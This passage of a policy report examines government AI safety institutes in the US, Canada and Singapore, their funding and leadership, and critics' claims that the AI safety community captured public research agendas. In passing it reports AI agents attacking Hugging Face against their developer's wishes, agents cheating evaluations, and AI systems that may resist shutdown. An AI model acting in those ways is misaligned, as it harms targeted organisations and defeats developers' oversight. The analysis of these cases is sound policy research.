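The centre did keep a testing role. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks for staff: writing security guidelines, making voluntary testing agreements with companies, comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems, coordinating with other agencies, and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The renaming did not change the centre's mission, since the opening lines differ from the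 2025 announcement mainly in replacing "AI" with "SI".

The centre's tests are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" favours misuse over the long-term risks that the AI safety community emphasises. Testers can show that a model finds a software flaw today, but they can't show in the same way that a more capable model would deceive its overseers in three years' time. The list includes backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems, so a researcher could look for hidden behaviour in a Chinese model under this heading but would need another justification to do the same work on an American one.

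### Control of the centre in 2026

The centre lost two directors in 2026. The government hired the first in April and dismissed them within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July, after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre temporarily. He was still doing both jobs in November.

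White House officials were meanwhile gaining influence. Around April, the month the centre went through two directors, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported the invitation and a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, citing the news website The Information. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

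In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but both describe decisions moving away from NIST.

Critics of the move feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed AI companies. Others thought the centre would gain prominence and perhaps more money. Both could easily happen, because an office close to the president can draw attention to a warning but has less freedom to publish one the president dislikes. In 2024, NIST's scientists had worried that one appointee's beliefs would affect their measurements. Since then, the elected government has been the greater threat to their independence.

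Administration officials agreed that the centre was short of money. At a House hearing in July, Kratsios said it needed more resources to recruit experts for temporary "tours of duty", since they could earn far more in industry. For illustration, if each expert cost $400,000 a year in pay, benefits and computing, $10 million would cover 25 people, with nothing left for other expenses.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has tried to solve both the legal and the financial problem. In June, the House Science Committee unanimously approved his bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would provide $20 million a year, but Obernolte thinks the centre needs nearly $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed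 an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would require. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have supported it.

Obernolte cited OpenAI's disclosure, made the week of the hearing, that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. This was an example of loss of control, which the centre's list of tasks doesn't mention. The incident helped his argument more than a research agenda could, because it gave members of Congress a real example of an AI system acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

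### What the American centre publishes

The centre tests models through voluntary agreements. By June 2026 it had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering joint research and tests before and after release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that officials had renegotiated earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directions. Companies can therefore influence the agenda through what they agree to, as in Britain, and a commerce secretary can influence it by issuing directions.

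In August 2026 members of Congress asked why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. By mid-November NIST was announcing new guidance from the centre on how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents while training and testing AI systems, a subject that had become urgent after the summer's attacks. The Associated Press's statement that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether is therefore too strong.

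Most of the centre's recent public assessments of named models cover Chinese ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, other DeepSeek models, and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. These reports serve the aim of tracking competition with China. They also cause less trouble than a critical report on an American company that has voluntarily let the government test its model. The public learns little from them about the systems most Americans use.

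Some of the less visible work is useful whatever the government's priorities. AI 800-3, a NIST report, argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to interpret a test. Suppose an AI model answers 80 of 100 chemistry questions correctly and gives the same answers every time. Its success rate on those questions is exactly 80%. But if the questions are a random sample of everything a chemist might ask, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, and the success rate across all such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. A second model that scores 84% on the test may be no better across all such questions, so readers could mistake chance for progress if evaluators don't say which success rate they mean.

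The centre has also written about AI agents that cheat in evaluations. Cheating is a form of reward hacking, a problem that entered the machine learning literature largely through the AI safety community. But it matters to every evaluator, because a model that finds the answers online will seem more capable than it is. Similarly, Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

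Civil society groups question whether government testing will matter if companies can choose their own examiners. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role it has when the largest AI companies are encouraged to build their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders. Companies can limit an outside evaluator's access or end the contract. A government centre that relies on voluntary agreements has only slightly more power, because a company can refuse to sign, though it would then have to explain why to the government.

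### Canada

Canada let researchers make more of the decisions. It launched its institute in November 2024 and split the work between two organisations. The National Research Council, a federal laboratory, carries out projects the government wants. CIFAR, a research organisation that brings together academics from different universities, awards grants for questions that researchers propose.

CIFAR was funding AI research before the safety institutes existed. In 2004, when few other funders believed in neural networks, it began to support a group led by Geoffrey Hinton, which Yoshua Bengio later helped to lead. The safety programme's first two directors came from neighbouring fields. Catherine Régis is a law professor in Montreal, and Nicolas Papernot studies the security and privacy of machine learning in Toronto.

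The early grants were correspondingly varied. One went to Bengio for work on making language models produce explanations that people can inspect, and another to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, for work on alignment through debate. Both subjects are close to the AI safety community's concerns. CIFAR also funded larger teams to help courts detect AI-generated evidence and to reduce bias against people who write in dialects. Britain's institute had ruled out a focus on bias a few months earlier, so the Canadian and British governments disagreed about whether bias belongs to AI safety.

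The AI safety community has therefore had some influence on the Canadian agenda, much of it through Bengio. He is also a pioneer of Canadian deep learning, and CIFAR would probably have listened to him even if the community had never existed. The community is more directly connected to the Alignment Project, which the Canadian institute and CIFAR both back. Canadian money there supports research on questions that Geoffrey Irving's team wrote in London. The shared fund's research outputs include the paper by Guan and colleagues on rewinding an AI model, but no public record shows which country's contribution paid for it.

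### Singapore

Singapore's institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre, which the government set up at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 to study technologies that let people and companies share data safely. For instance, two hospitals can train a model on all their patients' records without showing the records to each other. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends only the changes to the model's parameters, with random noise added to hide individual patients. Cryptographers and statisticians had developed such methods for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

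In May 2024 the government made the centre its AI safety institute, which kept the centre's host university and staff. Its research expanded to include testing, safer model design, the detection of AI-generated content, and governance. Most of these subjects are natural extensions of digital trust, and little of this first agenda can be traced to the AI safety community.

That community became more visible in 2025, when Singapore hosted a conference on research priorities. The organisers included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, along with Chinese and Singaporean academics. The conference produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which sorts research into three kinds: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The third includes ways to monitor and shut down AI systems that may resist, a standard subject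 on alignment forums. The document reflects the community's thinking much more than the Digital Trust Centre's original programme did, but its recommendations are the participants' own and don't oblige Singapore to pay for the work.

The other institutes also reflect the bodies that house them. Japan's is part of an agency that promotes information technology, and South Korea's belongs to a state laboratory for electronics and telecommunications. The European AI Office needs evidence to enforce the EU's AI Act. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluating models, with separate contracts for subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. "Loss of control" is an example of the AI safety community's vocabulary entering European law and procurement, although any qualified bidder can compete for the contracts.

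### The international network

Ten governments and the EU's executive arm agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate on AI safety science, and the institutes first met as a network in San Francisco that November. The initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Some, including Kenya and Australia, didn't yet have an institute. The network has no power over its members and no large budget of its own, so its main products are shared methods.

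The international network of safety institutes later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out the word "safety", as the American centre's does. According to NIST, the network has since published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement.

Singapore led one of the institutes' joint tests in 2025. Institutes and their partners tested two models whose weights are public in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They then used another AI model to evaluate each answer, and speakers of the language checked the evaluations.

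The models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the automatic judge also varied, which can distort the results. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts in each of two languages. If the judge recognises 90 of them in English but only 60 in Telugu, the model appears to give a third fewer harmful answers in Telugu, although the true number is the same. Testers who relied on the judge alone would wrongly prioritise English.

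Translation caused similar problems, because a literal version of an English prompt can sound unnatural or refer to a crime that works differently in another country. The participants recommended adapting translations to the local culture and giving human judges clearer instructions. The findings are modest, but a single institute could not easily have produced them, since few have staff who can judge answers in ten languages. The subject also came more from Singapore's position as a multilingual country than from the AI safety community, whose research has mostly been in English.

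## What do critics say about the safety community's influence on public research?

Critics of the public programmes make two opposite complaints. Some say a small network with wealthy donors captured the programmes and steered public money towards speculative risks and away from the harms AI already causes. Others, mostly inside the AI safety community, say established fields and ministers diluted the community's ideas by reinterpreting them, so the money went to research that advocates of those ideas would not have chosen. Both can happen in one programme, for instance if the community gets its questions into a call for proposals and specialists in something else win the grants.

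### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the investigation for Fortune. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow. Another senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such staff.

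Three months later, the same three senators were among the four who asked for the American safety institute's first $10 million. This is the closest link to public research money in the Washington story, but it doesn't show that a fellow suggested the request. The senators were already working on AI, which gave them a reason to want a fellow and to support the institute. The House Science Committee had fellows too, and its members soon criticised NIST over a possible grant to RAND, which has links to effective altruism.

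Politico documented the salaries and the placements. Critics inferred that these would lead Congress to worry about long-term risks and neglect rules that would restrict technology companies now.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* examined the funding of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places fellows in government offices. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start, and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Some had worked on export controls for advanced chips, a policy many effective altruists support. The newspaper asked Senator Jim Banks's office whether its fellow had helped shape a bill on chip exports, and got no answer.

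Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices decide what fellows work on. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still saw a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies that matter to their funder. His objection could hold even if nobody instructs the fellows, since people who apply for such posts may already share the funder's concerns. But the examples involve chips and legislation, so they are little evidence of influence on research grants.

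In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to a few donors. Open Philanthropy answered that it supports nonpartisan work on AI's risks and benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If the donors had manufactured the public's distrust, we would expect people to share the donors' fears.

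Sacks also disagreed with the critics of 2023, who thought talk of catastrophe protected technology companies from regulation. He thought it was a pretext for regulating them.

### Advisers in London

The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, investigated Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce in the same month as Politico's report. Its *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) profiles four people.

| Person | Ties to safety philanthropy | Ties to companies |
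|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Advised Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 | Worked at OpenAI until 2021 |
| Matt Clifford | None listed | Two DeepMind founders invested in his company |
| Yoshua Bengio | Open Philanthropy gave his institute, Mila, $2.4 million | Google gave Mila $10 million in grants that began between 2016 and 2022 |
| David Krueger | Five grants worth about $2.3 million | None listed |

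Most of the ties are on public record. The Citizens found some of Christiano's in Open Philanthropy's disclosure of its relationships with OpenAI. Byline Times presented the findings to a wider audience in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) and wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the $2.3 million. The Citizens' list of grants doesn't support the word "personally", and academic research grants usually pay for students, staff and computing.

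The Citizens inferred from careers and grants that the summit at Bletchley Park concentrated on existential risk because of the combined influence of big technology companies and effective altruism. The profiles leave out the board's three national security officials, who had their own reasons to worry about weapons and cyberattacks. Half of the evidence also concerns Google and OpenAI, whose influence on an agenda as companies is a different problem from the influence of donors.

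The investigators had a stronger complaint about secrecy. Byline Times asked the responsible department how its conflict-of-interest rules worked in practice, but the department didn't reply, so outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had stepped aside from a decision.

Novara Media's *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up* cited an anonymous Cabinet Office source who described a "revolving door" between the civil service and research centres linked to effective altruism. One example was a mentoring service for government careers, run by a civil servant who had taken a career break paid for by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Such contacts could spread ideas among officials who never appear on a list of advisers, but the example doesn't show a link to any research programme.

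### The study of the community's "epistemic culture"

The main academic study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), takes a sociological approach. It describes the safety community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examines the community's web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

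Ahmed and colleagues argue that the safety community's activities reinforce one another. In their opening illustration, a computer science student joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career in reducing AI risk and goes to work on language models at a technology company. The student's colleagues, reading and professional goals all come from one community. They infer that members' spread through companies, universities and policy organisations "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI".

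The study documents how the community sustains itself, but none of the four activities is a government grant scheme, so the study can't show how an idea from a forum got into a public budget. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to study rival groups in depth, such as AI ethics researchers who concentrate on present harms. Readers therefore can't tell whether the safety community is more close-knit than other academic fields, many of which also have their own journals, prizes and favourite funders.

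*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of conduct, draws on the study to warn of "monoculture". It would require researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check claims that insiders accept on trust.

People in the field have described the same danger. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which is mainly funded by Coefficient Giving, describes researchers and funders who share friends, offices and sometimes homes. Christiano, by then head of safety at the American institute, was married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability research "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Other researchers compared studies of scheming in AI models to the ape language research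 of 50 years ago, in which scientists saw what they hoped to see.

Insularity matters because a government may mistake one opinion for five. Suppose five advisers each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them follow the fifth, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, though their agreement will look just as impressive to the government.

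### Did present harms lose money?

Many civil society groups accept that advanced AI may be dangerous but object that the emphasis on this danger leaves out other issues. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* says existential concerns "often eclipsed" the material harms of corporate control over AI. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that narratives about long-term risk avoid democratic questions that technology alone can't settle. Academics at the Edinburgh Futures Institute wrote that no safety-critical field had ever got ahead of a technology's risks by narrowing the expertise it used.

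The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the testing method as well as the choice of risks. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that the institute found developers can manipulate tests of AI models, and that laboratory results are incomplete evidence of a model's safety. A hiring tool might pass every test and still do harm because of how managers use it.

The scope was narrow partly by design. The UK government gave its institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Bias in hiring software is a serious harm, but it is already well known, so it fits that mission poorly. The choice mattered beyond Britain because, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), no other safety institute was well resourced.

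The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from AI's present harms is easier to test than the argument about funding. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read headlines about catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, and the catastrophic headlines did not distract them from the immediate ones. The experiments can't settle the argument about funding, because a ministry can't spend the same money on both kinds of risk, even if people can worry about both.

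The evidence on funding is mixed. The Edinburgh academics list BRAID, a responsible AI programme, among large projects UKRI was funding. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as weapons. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. These budgets might have been larger if nobody had worried about catastrophe, but research on present harms clearly still had supporters.

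The taskforce's turn to safety mainly displaced ministers' earlier plans to use more AI, so Britain's first £100 million is a poor example of money taken from such research. Research on bias lost out more clearly in 2025, when ministers dropped it from the institute's remit, but the reason they gave was security.

### What *AI Safety for Everyone* counted

Some scientists argue that AI safety was never mainly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tested this in *AI Safety for Everyone* by reviewing the published literature. They searched two academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They kept 383, about one in seven, after rejecting papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give safety as a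 motive or applied only to one narrow use.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. From most to least common, they were:

1. Noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data
2. Lack of monitoring
3. Badly specified systems
4. Lack of control, including goals that differ from people's preferences
5. Unsafe exploration, when a system learns by trying dangerous actions
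6. Adversarial attacks
7. Conditions that change over time
8. Undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction or tampering with rewards

The few papers that directly discussed existential risk were in the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety engineering used for aircraft and power stations.

The paper's search terms helped produce this result. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so the search was bound to find many papers about noisy data. The search also left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, where the safety community publishes much of its work. The paper acknowledges these gaps.

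The review shows that governments had a large body of ordinary safety research to choose from. But its search closed on 1 November 2023, before the public programmes had produced much, and it counted papers rather than funding. NSF's first awards, which include work on robots and power systems, look rather like this literature. The Alignment Project's questions about debate between AI systems do not, so a programme's agenda can be narrow even when the field is broad.

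Part of the dispute is over what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find appealing the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but they argue that safety researchers often talk in ways that don't fit this view. On this view, research on bias is safety research, and a government that excludes it is setting a priority rather than following the definition.

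### Disclosure, peer review and outside scientists

Defenders of the programmes also point to safeguards. At NSF, the donors disclosed their role and could observe the peer review, but NSF chose the winners. That is a good answer to the suspicion that donors picked their friends, but it doesn't address complaints about the wording of the call for proposals.

Another reply is that many scientists from outside the community share its concerns. Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser and Stuart Russell, for example, all became known for other work. The Citizens treated Bengio's links to Google as a reason for doubt, but if every expert who agrees with the community counts as compromised, no evidence could refute the charge of capture. But Bengio has had a role in the British, Canadian and Singaporean efforts as well as at ARIA, so treating each as a separate endorsement counts him four times.

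### Dilution

Some members of the community had predicted dilution before NSF spent anything. In the 2022 forum debate about federal money, one member expected much of it to fund pointless research, and feared that many papers that missed the point would make AI risk look less credible. The same person worried more about harmful work, and gave the example of federally funded gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it.

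More than half of NSF's first projects were about robots and vehicles, so the first part of the prediction partly came true. Whether this counts as dilution depends on what Open Philanthropy wanted. It had backed a call whose rules suited engineers, and if it wanted to get more academics to work on safety, it succeeded.

Other safety researchers think universities are badly placed to do the work. Adam Gleave, who founded the non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support" the cost of training the most advanced models. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. An NSF project could last four years. On this view, even a grantee who shares the community's concerns may be studying obsolete models by the end. The objection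 is weaker for mathematical work, such as the theorems about debate, because it doesn't depend on a particular model.

Ministers can change an agenda more abruptly than academics can. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* observed that the renamed British institute would focus on harms with a clear perpetrator. An AI system that escapes control has no clear human perpetrator. Yet the institute still went on to fund the safety community's questions, launching the Alignment Project five months after the name change.

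The government's reasons for funding the research differed from the safety community's. Transformer reported that, at the launch, the government said "solving alignment removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". Many safety researchers would prefer some of those barriers to stay until the problem is solved. This difference may have little effect on a mathematician's work. It would matter more if the research showed that no known method was reliable, because a government that wanted faster adoption would have less reason to publicise the result.

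The clearest example of politicians diluting a safety agenda is the American institute, whose 2026 focus areas leave out loss of control. ARIA is a much weaker example, because Dalrymple and Ammann changed the Safeguarded AI programme themselves.

### Are the risks still speculative?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, applies the familiar risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The principle justifies some research into unlikely catastrophes, but it doesn't determine how much to spend or which of many unlikely catastrophes to study first.

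Critics had dismissed loss of control, among other possibilities, as a speculative distraction. "Speculative" can mean that something has never happened, or that nobody has a good reason to expect it. The criticism became harder to defend in the first sense in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had good reason to play down the attack, so its admission is strong evidence that it happened.

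The attack was not a catastrophe, though, and it doesn't show that a more capable system could resist every attempt to stop it. People who thought extinction was a remote possibility can still think so. The incident also makes present and future harms harder to separate, since any security researcher can now study a real case without accepting the community's predictions.

The attack makes research on loss of control look like a better use of public money, but it doesn't settle whether capture took place, because it can't show how officials reached their decisions in 2023. If improper influence led them to fund the research, that influence was wrong even if the research proves useful.

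### How to tell capture from persuasion

Experts often influence governments, and often for good reasons. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists conditions that help them do so: the issue is urgent and uncertain, and the experts know the decision-makers, have aims that fit the institutions' existing norms, get involved early, and are more credible and united than their rivals. Most of these conditions held in Britain in 2023. But they would help a mistaken group as much as a correct one, so their presence doesn't show whether the safety community persuaded the government or captured it.

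Officials are persuaded when they hear the arguments, can compare them with others and remain free to refuse. They are captured when money, staff or control of information determines the decision instead. The records of NSF's year of negotiation with the donors could help to distinguish the two. It would be capture if Open Philanthropy threatened to withdraw unless NSF included a topic that NSF's own specialists opposed, but not if NSF staff had already proposed the topic and the donation helped them pay for it. In Britain, it would help to have records of whom officials consulted before choosing the taskforce's priorities and why they rejected other proposals.

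Researchers could test the influence of fellows by comparing congressional offices that host one with similar offices that don't. As a hypothetical example, support for more AI safety research funding might rise from 10% to 40% of offices after they host a fellow, and from 10% to 30% of offices without one. Fellows might then account for 10 points of the 30-point increase, and the rest would have happened anyway. But the Washington Examiner counted only 15 offices with fellows, so 10 points is one or two offices, which could easily be chance.

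The Alignment Project could publish its reviewers' scores without names and say whether any funder's own criteria changed the ranking. It could also have reviewers score some proposals without knowing who wrote them. If applicants with ties to the safety community did much better when reviewers knew their names, connections would partly explain their success.

Geoffrey Irving has left the British institute, which still lists alignment among its research areas. This is consistent with the institute having been persuaded that the work matters, but institutions also continue old work out of habit or because they have signed contracts. Stronger evidence of persuasion would be officials with no ties to the safety community choosing to fund the same questions again when they were free to spend a new budget on something else.
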